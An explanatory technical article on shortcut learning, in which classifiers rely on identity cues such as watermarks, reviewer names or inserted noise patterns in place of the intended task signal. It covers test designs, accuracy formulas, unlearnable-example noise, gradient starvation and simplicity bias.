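# Shortcut learning from identity cues in noisy training data

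## What is an identity cue, and how does it differ from ordinary noise?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model learns a rule that gives right answers on its training data, and on more data from the same source, but is not the rule its makers wanted. Some of these rules rely on information about where an example came from, such as a photographer's watermark, a metal token on a hospital's X-ray or a reviewer's name. This information has nothing to do with the question the model is supposed to answer, but if it correlates with the right answer, the model can use it instead of doing the task. The model then scores very well until it is tested on examples without that information.

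To build a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, developers might collect several thousand reviews and attach the correct answer, called the label, to each. A training algorithm uses most of these reviews to adjust the model's internal settings in small steps so that its answers move closer to the labels. The developers keep the rest as held-out data. The model's accuracy, the share of held-out reviews it gets right, estimates how well it will do on new reviews. Developers usually split the collection at random, so any oddity in how the reviews were collected appears in both parts.

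The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the probability of the answer it gives is its confidence. Training works on a related number, the cross-entropy loss. For N examples it is

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(correct label of example i)

or in words, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, averaged over examples. A probability of 0.99 on the correct label costs 0.01, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. So a model that is 99% sure of the wrong answer has high confidence and a very high loss on the same review. The formula has no term for how the model arrived at its probability. An answer that rests on the reviewer's opinion and an answer that rests on the reviewer's name cost the same.

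### Cues and shortcuts

An identity cue is a feature that reveals who or what produced an example (a person, name, device, site or source tag) and predicts the example's label in the training data. A signature that appears equally often in every category is not an identity cue, because it identifies the source but doesn't help predict the label.

A well-known case comes from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs used for years in an object-recognition contest. According to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), about one in five of its horse pictures has a watermark in the lower left corner, and a classifier that had learned to use the watermark failed when it was removed. The pictures were collected automatically from the photo site Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that neither the organisers nor the participants noticed the copyright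 watermarks for many years. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered them using relevance maps, which mark the parts of a picture that contribute most to a model's answer. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), the watermark contributed to the answer "horse" in a model built on Fisher vectors, an older technique. For a neural network, the maps highlighted other parts of the pictures in the group of horse images they examined. An identity cue can therefore be present in the data without a given model relying on it.

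An artefact is any feature of the data that is not part of the task. It is an inserted artefact if an experimenter or a data pipeline put it there. The task signal is the part of the input that the makers want the model to use, such as the horse or the reviewer's opinion. Coverage is the share of training examples that carry the cue. The one in five above is not coverage, because it counts only the horse pictures. Reliability is the share of the examples carrying the cue in which it points to the correct label. Full noise means that every training example carries an inserted artefact, so coverage is 100%.

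A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails when the accidental correlation it relies on is absent or reversed. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrated this with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same arrangement well, but when the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), and nothing in the pictures shows which one a person intended.

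Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data on which they fail. Many possible rules fail even on the training data. An overfitted rule fits the training data but fails on held-out data of the same kind. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works. Most benchmarks split data randomly into training and held-out sets, which catches overfitting but cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

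Shortcut learning was known long before it had that name. In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans drew crowds by appearing to do sums, but he was responding to involuntary body language in the people around him. Geirhos and colleagues add the story of laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. They also list earlier machine-learning names for the problem, including dataset bias, learning under covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, and propose "shortcut learning" as the common term. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) later surveyed the field more broadly, under the heading of spurious correlations, in *The Clever Hans Mirage*. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) tried to clarify the vocabulary. They noted that many papers call the shortcut feature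 a "confounder", and recommended keeping that word for its causal sense, a common cause that makes two things correlate. They also separated correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds tending to be near water, from those that arise in collecting the data. Their example of the second kind is an identity cue, a photographer's signature that appears on the waterbird pictures and on none of the landbird pictures.

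### What makes a feature spurious

Formal definitions usually split the input into a core part and a spurious part. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, state two conditions, which for a label y come to this:

- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)
- in deployment, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

For example, the core part could be the text of a film review and the spurious part the reviewer's name. During training, using the name along with the text predicts the label better than using the text alone, but in deployment it doesn't.

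The definition misses one case. If the text fully determined every label, the name could add no information about the label in training either, so even a perfectly reliable name would not count as spurious, although a model could still rely on it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) avoids this problem by defining core features as those that keep the same relation to the label in training and test data, and spurious features as those that do not. This definition also covers a cue whose relation to the label reverses between training and test data, even though such a cue still carries information about the label.

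Jiang and colleagues instead describe the spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues rightly object that a spurious correlation can be perfect in the data, as it is when the name on every review reliably predicts the label. They call a feature spurious if it is irrelevant to the task as somebody intends it, so their definition depends on human judgement. If the task were to recognise habitats, the water behind the bird would be relevant and the bird would be spurious. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, write that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. They offer one that depends on the model as well as the data. It compares how strongly each of two features misleads the model on pairs of examples where the features disagree.

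These disputes matter less for a reviewer's name than they might for the background of a bird photo, because nobody intends a model to use the name. Film reviews are also ambiguous enough that the text leaves some labels in doubt.

### Three things called noise

People who work with data call almost anything unwanted in it "noise". Random changes to inputs, such as scattered typing errors or grain in a photograph, make the task signal harder to extract. They are unrelated to the label, so a model cannot use them to predict it.

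Random label noise replaces some labels at random without changing the reviews, so a glowing review may be labelled "negative". If a fifth of the labels in a two-way problem are wrong, even a perfect classifier will match only four fifths of them. A large network can memorise the wrong labels individually, but this doesn't help it classify new reviews.

Unlike ordinary noise, an artefact correlated with the label gives the model something new to predict from. Predictions based on it work on the training data and on every held-out example that carries the artefact in the same way.

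*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows that the effect of random noise on training can depend on how the noise is assigned to pictures. The researchers wanted to make personal pictures useless to anyone who trained on them without permission. They altered every training picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, by amounts too slight for the eye to see. When they added fresh random noise to each picture, the network learned much as usual. They then used one random pattern for all the pictures in each category, and the network ended up learning the patterns and little of the content, especially after about the fifteenth pass through the data. The noise had the same size limit in both cases.

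They also made noise separately for each picture and optimised it so that the correct label became easy to fit. This noise is not random, because the optimisation uses the label. It cut one network's accuracy on clean pictures from about 95% to 20%.

Random noise cannot serve as a cue, but it can make a model rely more on one by weakening the task signal. Li and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with their category, and found that random noise in the images strengthened the reliance on colour. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, found the same effect with random label noise in text. In one experiment, on Amazon book reviews, they first corrupted a fifth of the labels and then inserted a token that agreed with the resulting label in 80% of training examples on average. The token therefore helped predict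 the wrong labels as well as the right ones, which the content of the review could not do. A model with ordinary training scored 81% on held-out reviews with the same correlation, about what the token alone would give, and 12% when the researchers reversed the correlation. With more label noise, models with ordinary training relied on the token even more.

### One review in three forms

Suppose, then, that a model which uses only the text of film reviews gets 80% of them right. The remaining fifth are ironic, or mixed, or too short to tell. Now a data pipeline puts an invented reviewer's name in front of the training reviews, "Anna Keller" where the label is positive and "Tom Brandt" where it is negative. The same negative review can appear in three test sets:

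| Test set | The review | The name indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Tom Brandt: The jokes fall flat and I left early. | negative (correct) |
| Clean | The jokes fall flat and I left early. | nothing |
| Conflict | Anna Keller: The jokes fall flat and I left early. | positive (wrong) |

In the matched test set, the cue appears in the same way as in the training data, as it would in a random split. A model can score high on this set by using the text, the name, or any mixture of the two. The clean test set measures how well the model does without the name. If the model does badly there, it depends on the name, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it ever learned to use the text.

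In the conflict test set, the name indicates one answer and the text another. The cue-following rate is the share of these examples on which the model gives the answer the cue indicates. Geirhos and colleagues list such tests among the promising ones. An example from vision is a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) gives the expected accuracies for a model that uses only an inserted pattern: 100% when the pattern matches the label, 0% when it contradicts the label, and one in K when the pattern is random and there are K categories.

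In an experiment close to the film example, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) placed actors' names in IMDB film reviews. It tested each review with its original actor, with an actor associated with positive reviews in training, and with one associated with negative reviews. An actor's name does not reveal who wrote a review, so it is an inserted artefact and not strictly an identity cue, but the design is the same. The language model GPT-2 classified about 77% of the original reviews correctly. The paper's shortcut frequency and purity ratio correspond to coverage and reliability.

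Grunenwald and colleagues reused the set-up with Morgan Freeman as the positive name and Adam Sandler as the negative one, at an insertion rate of 5%. Their conventionally trained model scored 75.9% on untouched reviews, 87.0% when the name agreed with the label and 57.4% on conflict reviews, where the name contradicted the label. Because there were only two possible answers, every error on a conflict review matched the name, so the cue-following rate was 42.6%. The name did not cause all of these errors, since the model got 24.1% of the reviews wrong with no name inserted. The model scored 75.5% on ordinary held-out data, where few reviews carried a name, so that score would not have revealed its reliance on the names.

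## Why do training scores become near-perfect when every example carries the cue?

If few reviews carry a name, using the names adds little to a model's overall score. If every review carries a name that matches its label, a model can get all of them right without using the text. Between these extremes, the coverage c, the reliability r and the task accuracy a (the share of reviews a model gets right from the text alone) determine the best possible score.

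### The best attainable score

Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and the text of each review indicates one label, positive or negative, which is right with probability a. When a name is present, it indicates the right label with probability r, and its errors are independent of the text's errors. Both a and r are at least one half.

On a review without a name, a model can only follow the text, so it is right with probability a. On a review with a name, there are four cases:

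| Text | Name | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | a · r |
| right | wrong | a · (1 − r) |
| wrong | right | (1 − a) · r |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − a) · (1 − r) |

When the text and the name agree, the model should give the answer they share, which adds a · r to its score. When they disagree, it has no way to tell which one is wrong, so the best it can do is always side with the same one. Siding with the text gives a total of a · r + a · (1 − r) = a. Siding with the name gives a · r + (1 − a) · r = r. The better policy scores max(r, a), the larger of the two numbers. Over the whole dataset, then,

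best score = c · max(r, a) + (1 − c) · a

In the film example, a is 0.80 and the names are perfectly reliable, so r is 1. The best score is 0.80 with no names, 0.90 when half the reviews carry one, 0.98 at 90% coverage and 1.00 at full coverage. At full coverage, the model can use the names to classify even the ironic, mixed and very short reviews, which made up the fifth it got wrong when there were no names.

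At full coverage, the formula reduces to max(r, 0.80), so reliability raises the score only when r is above 0.80. Names that are right 60% or 70% of the time leave the score at 0.80, names that are right 90% of the time raise it to 0.90, and names that are always right raise it to 1.00.

That flat stretch comes from treating the text as a single yes-or-no prediction. Real reviews vary in how clear they are. Suppose the text determines the label in 60% of reviews and gives no hint in the other 40%. A model that uses only the text still scores 0.80, since it guesses half of the unclear reviews correctly. But a name that predicts the label correctly 70% of the time helps with the unclear reviews, and the best score rises to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88. In such cases the formula gives a lower bound on the best score.

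Even with a single verdict, a 70% reliable name lowers the minimum cross-entropy loss from 0.50 to 0.45, because the model can be more confident when the name and the text agree and less confident when they don't. Training minimizes the loss, so a model can learn a cue that doesn't improve its accuracy.

### Why clean accuracy can fall all at once

The formula describes data that carry the cue as the training set does, so it does not determine how a model will do on the clean test set. When names are perfectly reliable, the rule "use the name if there is one, otherwise use the text" achieves the best score at any coverage and still gets 80% of clean reviews right. At full coverage, however, every training review has a name, so the rule "use the name if there is one, otherwise guess" has the same training score and loss, but it gets only 50% of clean reviews right.

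The change is abrupt because learning from the text can lower the loss substantially only on reviews without names. Once a model uses the name to assign a probability of 0.99 to the correct label, the loss on that review is 0.01, so the text can lower it by at most 0.01. On a review without a name, a model that ignores the text has a loss of 0.69, and only the text can lower it. A set of 10,000 reviews contains 1,000 reviews without names at 90% coverage, 100 at 99% and none at 100%. A model can learn a good deal about the language of film reviews from 1,000 examples and less from 100. Clean accuracy can therefore stay fairly high while a useful number of these reviews remains, rather than falling in proportion as coverage rises.

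The text becomes completely redundant only if the names are also perfectly reliable. If every review has a name but 5% of the names point to the wrong label, 500 of the 10,000 reviews have a misleading name, and the text can lower the loss on those.

### Memorising the data and using the cue

A near-perfect training score can also come from memorisation. Of three idealised models trained on reviews that all carry a perfectly reliable name, one has memorised the label of every training review and guesses on the rest, one uses only the name, and one uses only the text.

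| Model | Training set | Matched test set | Clean test set | Conflict test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Uses the name | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Uses the text | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A validation split, which is data held out for checking models during development, makes memorisation easy to detect because the memorising model's score drops from 100% to 50%. But if the split comes from the same corrupted pool as the training data, it is a matched test set, and the model that uses only the name still scores 100%.

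The split can even do harm, because developers often train several models and keep the one with the highest validation score. Here, they would discard the only model that can do the task, which scores 80%, in favor of one that scores 100%.

### Pictures altered to be useless for training

Unlearnable examples provide a good test of this account, because the people who make them choose the coverage and reliability of the cue. Huang and colleagues made their optimised noise, which they call error-minimising noise, by extending ordinary training. To lower the loss, they adjusted the pictures as well as the network's weights:

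minimise over the weights and over δ: average loss of f(x + δ) on label y, with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here f is the network, x is a picture, y is its label and δ is the noise added to the picture. The limit ε is usually 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

The procedure alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting the noise. It first trains a randomly initialised network for a few steps on the pictures with their current noise. It then holds the network fixed and changes the noise on each picture in small steps that raise the probability of the correct label, cutting back any change that exceeds the limit. These rounds repeat until the network's error on the altered pictures is below 1% if each picture has its own noise, or below 10% if each category shares one pattern. Yu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2022) that the aim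 is to bring the loss so close to zero that almost no error is left for training to correct.

The stopping rule guarantees a near-perfect training score for the network that helped make the noise. Other networks also reach near-perfect scores, but this alone doesn't indicate a problem, because a large network fits almost all of CIFAR-10 even when the pictures are clean. The difference appears on the clean test set. Yu and colleagues measured it at several levels of coverage with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. At each level, they trained one network on the clean and altered pictures together and another on the clean pictures alone. They used both Huang and colleagues' noise and a much simpler synthetic noise of their own.

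| Coverage | Clean pictures alone | With error-minimising noise | With synthetic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| 100% | – | 19.9% | 13.5% |

As coverage rises from 20% to 90%, the clean part of the training set shrinks from 40,000 pictures to 5,000, and clean accuracy falls by about nine points. Altering the last 5,000 lowers it by another 65 points. The altered pictures help very little at every coverage level. Adding 45,000 of them to 5,000 clean ones raises clean accuracy by about three points.

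The pattern doesn't depend on the recipe for the noise. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, compared eight kinds, and found clean accuracies of 70% to 82% at 90% coverage and 9% to 30% at full coverage. They also derived the pattern from a single step of training. Let g_clean and g_altered be the average gradients on the clean and altered pictures, meaning the directions in the space of weights in which the loss rises fastest. For a small learning rate η, one step changes the loss on the clean pictures by

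−η · [c · (g_clean · g_altered) + (1 − c) · |g_clean|²]

If the two gradients are at right angles, the first term is zero. The network then learns from the clean pictures as if the altered ones weren't there, but at 1 − c times the speed. That is a tenth of the speed at 90% coverage and zero at 100%.

The right angle is an assumption, and Liu and colleagues' own measurements support it only later in training. They trained networks on altered pictures alone and measured the cosine between the gradients from altered and clean pictures. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. It was between 0.6 and 0.75 before training, and above 0.99 during the first pass through the data for five of the eight kinds of noise. By the tenth pass it was within 0.1 of zero for all eight. So early in training, altered pictures can push a network in much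 the same direction as clean ones.

Altered pictures can also lower accuracy more than the derivation allows. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a network scored 91.16% when trained on only the clean half of a dataset, and 69.68% when an altered half was added. The noise in that work was designed for a different purpose, to raise the error of even the best possible classifier. So with this kind of data, accuracy typically falls steeply only when nearly every example is altered, but it can fall steeply sooner.

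### Coverage within a category

A category can also be fully covered even when overall coverage is low. Yu and colleagues altered every picture in one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, so overall coverage was 10%. When the alteration was error-minimising noise, the network correctly classified 94.6% of clean test pictures from the other nine categories, but only 2.4% of those from the altered category. When they altered five categories, it correctly classified 93.8% from the unaltered categories and 3.1% from the altered ones.

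Every training picture in an altered category carried the noise, so the network never had to recognise the objects in that category without it. When the noise is missing, the network's score on these objects is well below the 10% that guessing would give. This is probably because the absence of the noise has become a cue too, since every training picture without it belonged to one of the other categories.

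The same thing happened with faces. Yu and colleagues trained a network to identify the 10,575 people in the WebFace collection, after adding their synthetic noise to the training pictures of 50 of them, a tiny part of the data. The network identified these 50 people in 13.6% of their clean test pictures, and everyone else in more than 80%.

### A cue that simple models can find

Noise this faint might work by damaging the pictures, by hiding what is in them, or by serving as a cue. Yu and colleagues trained a linear model on the noise alone, giving each piece the label of the picture it came from. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results for each category and picks the category with the highest total.

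The linear model classified all of the noise correctly for four of the five methods tested, including error-minimising noise, and 91.5% of it for the fifth. On clean pictures, the same kind of model classified 49.9% correctly. These are training accuracies, but a linear model with about 3,000 weights per category is far too small to have reached them by memorising 50,000 arbitrary labels. The noise is therefore almost linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries in the space of pixel values divide one category's noise from another's.

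Next, they made linearly separable noise directly, without optimising anything or looking at the pictures. They assigned each category a corner of a high-dimensional cube and scattered random points around it, one for each picture in the category. They stretched each coordinate of a point into an 8×8-pixel patch to form a coarse mosaic, then added a faint version of the mosaic to the corresponding picture. This is the synthetic noise in the table above. At full coverage it worked slightly better than error-minimising noise, and it took under three seconds to make, while error-minimising noise took about an hour.

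Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient for such noise to succeed, but one of their own experiments suggests that this is too strong. When they gave each pixel its own value instead of using patches, clean accuracy stayed high, even though the noise came from the same separable points. Their training procedure randomly cropped and flipped the pictures, as is usual, and this apparently makes noise without patches ineffective. A cue has to remain recognisable after any processing before the network.

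Linear separability isn't necessary either. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) tested autoregressive noise, in which each pixel's value depends on its neighbours. A linear model could classify only 39.6% of this noise, worse than its 53.9% on clean pictures. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on pictures with the noise scored 13.8% on the clean test set. A convolutional network with only two layers can separate the noise, so the shared property seems to be that a small network can easily find the pattern, whether or not it is linear.

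Liu and colleagues took the linear idea furthest, with a construction that uses no deep network at all. They train a linear classifier on the clean pictures and then adjust the noise on each picture with two aims. The classifier should assign the noise, taken alone, to the picture's category, and it should be undecided between categories when they subtract the noise from the picture:

0.9 · cross-entropy(f(δ), y) + 0.1 · divergence(f(x − δ), equal probabilities)

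The divergence measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from being equal. The altered picture is x − δ. The whole procedure took 41 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with 1,650 seconds for error-minimising noise. Five different deep networks trained on the result scored between 13% and 20% on clean pictures. The noise was designed without any knowledge of these networks, so it can't depend on their peculiarities.

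Liu and colleagues suspect that all noise of this kind makes deep networks behave more like linear models. They made tiny changes to the test pictures, chosen to increase each network's loss. A network trained on data of which half was altered lost 44 points of accuracy, while one trained on only the clean half lost 28. This evidence is indirect, because networks can be fragile for other reasons.

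### Moving the noise and removing it

A network that uses the noise as a cue should also respond to it on pictures it has never seen, which a network that had only memorised its training pictures could not do. To test this, Liu and colleagues added noise from randomly chosen training pictures to clean test pictures. There were ten categories, so about nine in ten test pictures carried noise from the wrong category, which makes this very nearly a conflict test set. A network trained on data from their linear construction chose the category the noise came from 96.4% of the time, and the figure was 99.5% for autoregressive noise.

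Robust error-minimising noise doesn't fit this pattern. It is made with a variant of Huang and colleagues' method that uses a network trained to resist small changes to its input. Networks trained on this noise do badly on clean pictures, but they followed the transplanted noise only 18% of the time, so it is not a cue that a network can recognise regardless of the picture. Perhaps it works only in combination with the picture for which it was made.

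Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed the cue instead. They fitted a linear model to the altered pictures, which gave them one set of weights for each of the ten categories. Each set defines a direction in the 3,072-dimensional space of pixel values. They subtracted the part of each picture that lay along these directions and trained a new network on what remained.

For error-minimising noise with one pattern per category, clean accuracy rose from 14.5% to 90.0%. Training on clean pictures put through the same subtraction gave 90.2%. So the altered pictures still contained the information about the objects, but the first network hadn't learned a rule that used it. With noise made separately for each picture, accuracy rose only from 24.6% to 65.2%. With autoregressive noise it didn't rise, as one would expect if a linear model can't find the pattern.

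### How unlearnable are these pictures?

Ye, Su and Qian (2025) found in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* that the same kinds of noise do little harm when a network learns several tasks. They trained one network on Taskonomy, a dataset whose pictures are labeled for many tasks, to classify scenes, find keypoints, estimate distances and divide pictures into regions. Adding the noise to the training pictures barely reduced the network's performance on any of these tasks.

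The account so far explains part of this. A pattern that indicates "kitchen" doesn't indicate how far away each point in the kitchen is, so the network can lower its loss on distances only by using what the picture shows, even if every picture carries the pattern. But scene classification also survived, though the cue was still available for that task. Ye and colleagues suggest this happened because the tasks pull the network's weights in conflicting directions, and because the noise has fewer distinct features than the pictures and is more fragile.

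They conclude that shortcuts are only one of the factors that make data unlearnable, and they propose a measure called unlearnable distance. It compares how many parameters still strongly affect the training loss when a network trains on altered pictures with how many do when it trains on clean ones. A value near 0 means little normal learning takes place. Data that are close to unlearnable for one network may not be for another. For error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, the value was 0.19 with ResNet-18 and 1.57 with a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

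However, unlearnable distance can disagree sharply with test accuracy. On a set of 100 ImageNet categories, error-minimising noise and a type of adversarial noise both reduced clean accuracy to 1.2%, about the level of guessing, but their unlearnable distances were 0.01 and 2.27 respectively. The measure may be informative about the course of training, but it can't replace a clean test set for checking whether a model works.

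When every training example carries the cue, the data don't determine what a model should do without it, so what the model learned beforehand can also affect its performance on clean examples. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on pictures with error-minimising noise. It scored 16.4% on clean pictures when it started from random weights, and 61.8% when it had been pretrained on ImageNet. The pretrained network scored 84.1% when it was trained on clean pictures instead. Replacing the pretrained layers one after another with random ones steadily reduced the benefit of pretraining.

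Pretraining seems to help against this noise partly because the noise is so fine-grained. According to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), the early layers of a pretrained network respond mainly to the coarse structure of natural images, and filter out finer patterns if they stay frozen during further training. Pretraining does not protect against all noise, however. Li, Xu and colleagues optimised patterns so that a pretrained network would give the pattern's category even when the picture showed something else, and clean accuracy fell to 14.4%. A reviewer's name needs no such optimisation because it is ordinary text, and there is no reason to expect a pretrained language model to filter it out.

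## Why does a model prefer the cue to the task?

When every training review carries a name that reliably predicts its label, the data do not determine whether a model should use the name or the text, even if the text is also enough to predict every label. Yet models usually learn to use the name. A classifier with only two weights shows how this happens.

### The first step of training

Logistic regression is a linear model that turns its score, the weighted sum of the features, into a probability. Let the label y be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The task feature equals y and the cue equals 3y, so both predict the label perfectly, but the cue is three times as large. The margin is the score multiplied by the label. It is positive when the model is right, and it grows as the model becomes more confident:

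margin = 1 · w_task + 3 · w_cue

p(correct label) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

At each step, training changes a weight by

learning rate · size of the feature · p(wrong label)

Both weights start at zero, so the model gives each label a probability of 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the first step raises the task weight to 0.5 and the cue weight to 1.5. The margin is then 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, and the probability of the wrong label drops to 0.0067. In the next step, the task weight grows by 0.0067 instead of 0.5. The task feature is as informative as before, but learning depends on the model's remaining error, and the cue has removed almost all of it.

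| Test example | Margin | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Matched (cue agrees) | 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 | 99.3% |
| Clean (cue absent) | 0.5 | 62% |
| Conflict (cue reversed) | 0.5 − 4.5 = −4 | 2% |

On the conflict example, the model gives the wrong answer with a confidence of 98%.

Further training changes little. The cue weight stays three times as large as the task weight, so the cue contributes nine times as much to the margin. After another thousand steps, the task weight is only about 0.92, which gives 72% confidence on a clean example. Without the cue, the task weight would have reached about 6.9 by then, giving 99.9% confidence.

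Even so, this model gets every clean example right. The task feature is never wrong and nothing else affects the score, so any positive weight is enough. Clean accuracy falls only if the task signal is noisy, so that other influences on the score can outweigh a small task weight. Suppose the irrelevant words in a review shift the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. A task weight of 0.5 then gives the right answer on 69% of clean reviews, and a weight of 3 on 99.9%. Real reviews are more like this, since many words are weak evidence of the reviewer's opinion and few are conclusive.

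The kind of noise matters. If the task feature were a single yes-or-no hint that was wrong in a fifth of the reviews, a model that gave it any positive weight would still classify 80% of clean reviews correctly, the most the hint allows.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They described how the most frequent features in a dataset can prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative. A name that appears in a thousand reviews affects the weights a thousand times in each pass through the data, while a word like "tedious" affects them only in the few reviews that contain it. The names may already have brought the loss on those few reviews close to zero.

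A proof for a small network shows that the time needed to reach a given accuracy on a category is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the category's inputs and to the category's share of the data. The proof assumes that each category consists of one input repeated many times. It explains why the network learns larger and more frequent inputs faster, but it does not cover two features competing within the same example.

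In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) analysed that competition. They defined the strength of a feature from the way the network's outputs depend on its weights at the start of training. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens with cross-entropy loss when two features of unequal strength are slightly coupled, meaning they occur in the same examples. The weaker feature can therefore permanently lose influence, rather than just being learned later. The proof applies to networks so wide that their output is practically a linear function of their weights.

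They illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network can fit the book by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. In their view, learning to follow the arrows is harmful only because training then no longer pushes the network to learn chess.

Spectral decoupling penalises large scores so that a network can't remove nearly all of the loss by relying ever more heavily on one feature. One test used handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label in 80% of one part of the training data and 90% of the other. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a model that used only the shapes could reach at most 75% accuracy. In the test set, the colour pointed to the wrong label 90% of the time. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training set and 23.7% on the test set. Training with the penalty gave 70.0% and 68.4%.

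The penalised network learned both the colours and the shapes, and it still followed the colours when the researchers erased the digits. The researchers used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty, so the experiment shows that the network could learn the shapes, but not that the method would work on an unknown cue. Colour was also a better predictor than shape in the training data, so the ordinary network's preference for it was partly justified.

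### Simple features and easily extracted ones

A network can also prefer a worse predictor. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. One piece is enough if all positive examples have high values and all negative ones have low values, but four are needed if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

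In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features the networks used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which destroys its relation to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others made no difference. Networks trained on pictures of a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck, likewise used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

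They then added noise to the simple feature, limiting it to at most 95% accuracy, while the banded features still allowed 100%. The networks kept relying on the simple feature. In this case, simplicity bias, the researchers' term for this tendency, reduces accuracy even on data from the same source as the training set.

A reviewer's name is simple in the everyday sense because the same word always points to the same label, whereas "not as dull as I feared" requires a model to combine several words. But counting straight pieces doesn't measure this kind of simplicity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work had no general definition of a feature, so it used partly artificial datasets with easily identified features. Their own definition and proof apply to networks with one hidden layer.

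In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data in which they varied each property separately, and compared a network's reliance on a feature with that of the statistically best classifier. In one setting the task feature was right 90% of the time and the cue 85%, but the cue's values were 64 times as large. Networks relied on the cue more than its predictivity justified, and deeper networks did so more strongly.

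The size of an object in a picture had a similar effect. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour was the better predictor. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, the network also relied on the background more than the best classifier would. Covering parts of the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds whose background pointed to the wrong answer.

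Hermann and colleagues found almost no such bias in linear models. They also proved that, by their measure, the bias is absent in linear networks and present in networks with ReLU units. These units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The results appear to contradict the two-feature example, where the model is linear and the larger feature dominates.

The difference comes from the data. In their experiments the categories overlap, so no weights can classify everything correctly, and full training leads to a single best set of weights. A feature three times as large ends up with a third of the weight. In the two-feature example the categories are separable, so the loss can always fall further, and the sizes of the features continue to determine the direction in which the weights grow.

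### The preference for large margins

Perfect separability is also central to Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They ask why a model would rely on an imperfect cue when a perfect task feature is available. In their example, each input consists of

- a task feature that always equals the label,
- a cue ten times as large that agrees with the label in 90% of training examples, and
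- 298 random numbers that have nothing to do with the label.

A linear model trained on 1,000 such examples scored 100% in training. On test data in which the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. A single weight on the task feature would have classified both sets perfectly.

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as margins grow, even when every answer is already right. Earlier work showed that a linear model trained with this loss on separable data approaches the max-margin solution. That solution is the smallest set of weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The cue is ten times as large as the task feature, so it can produce the same margin with a tenth of the weight.

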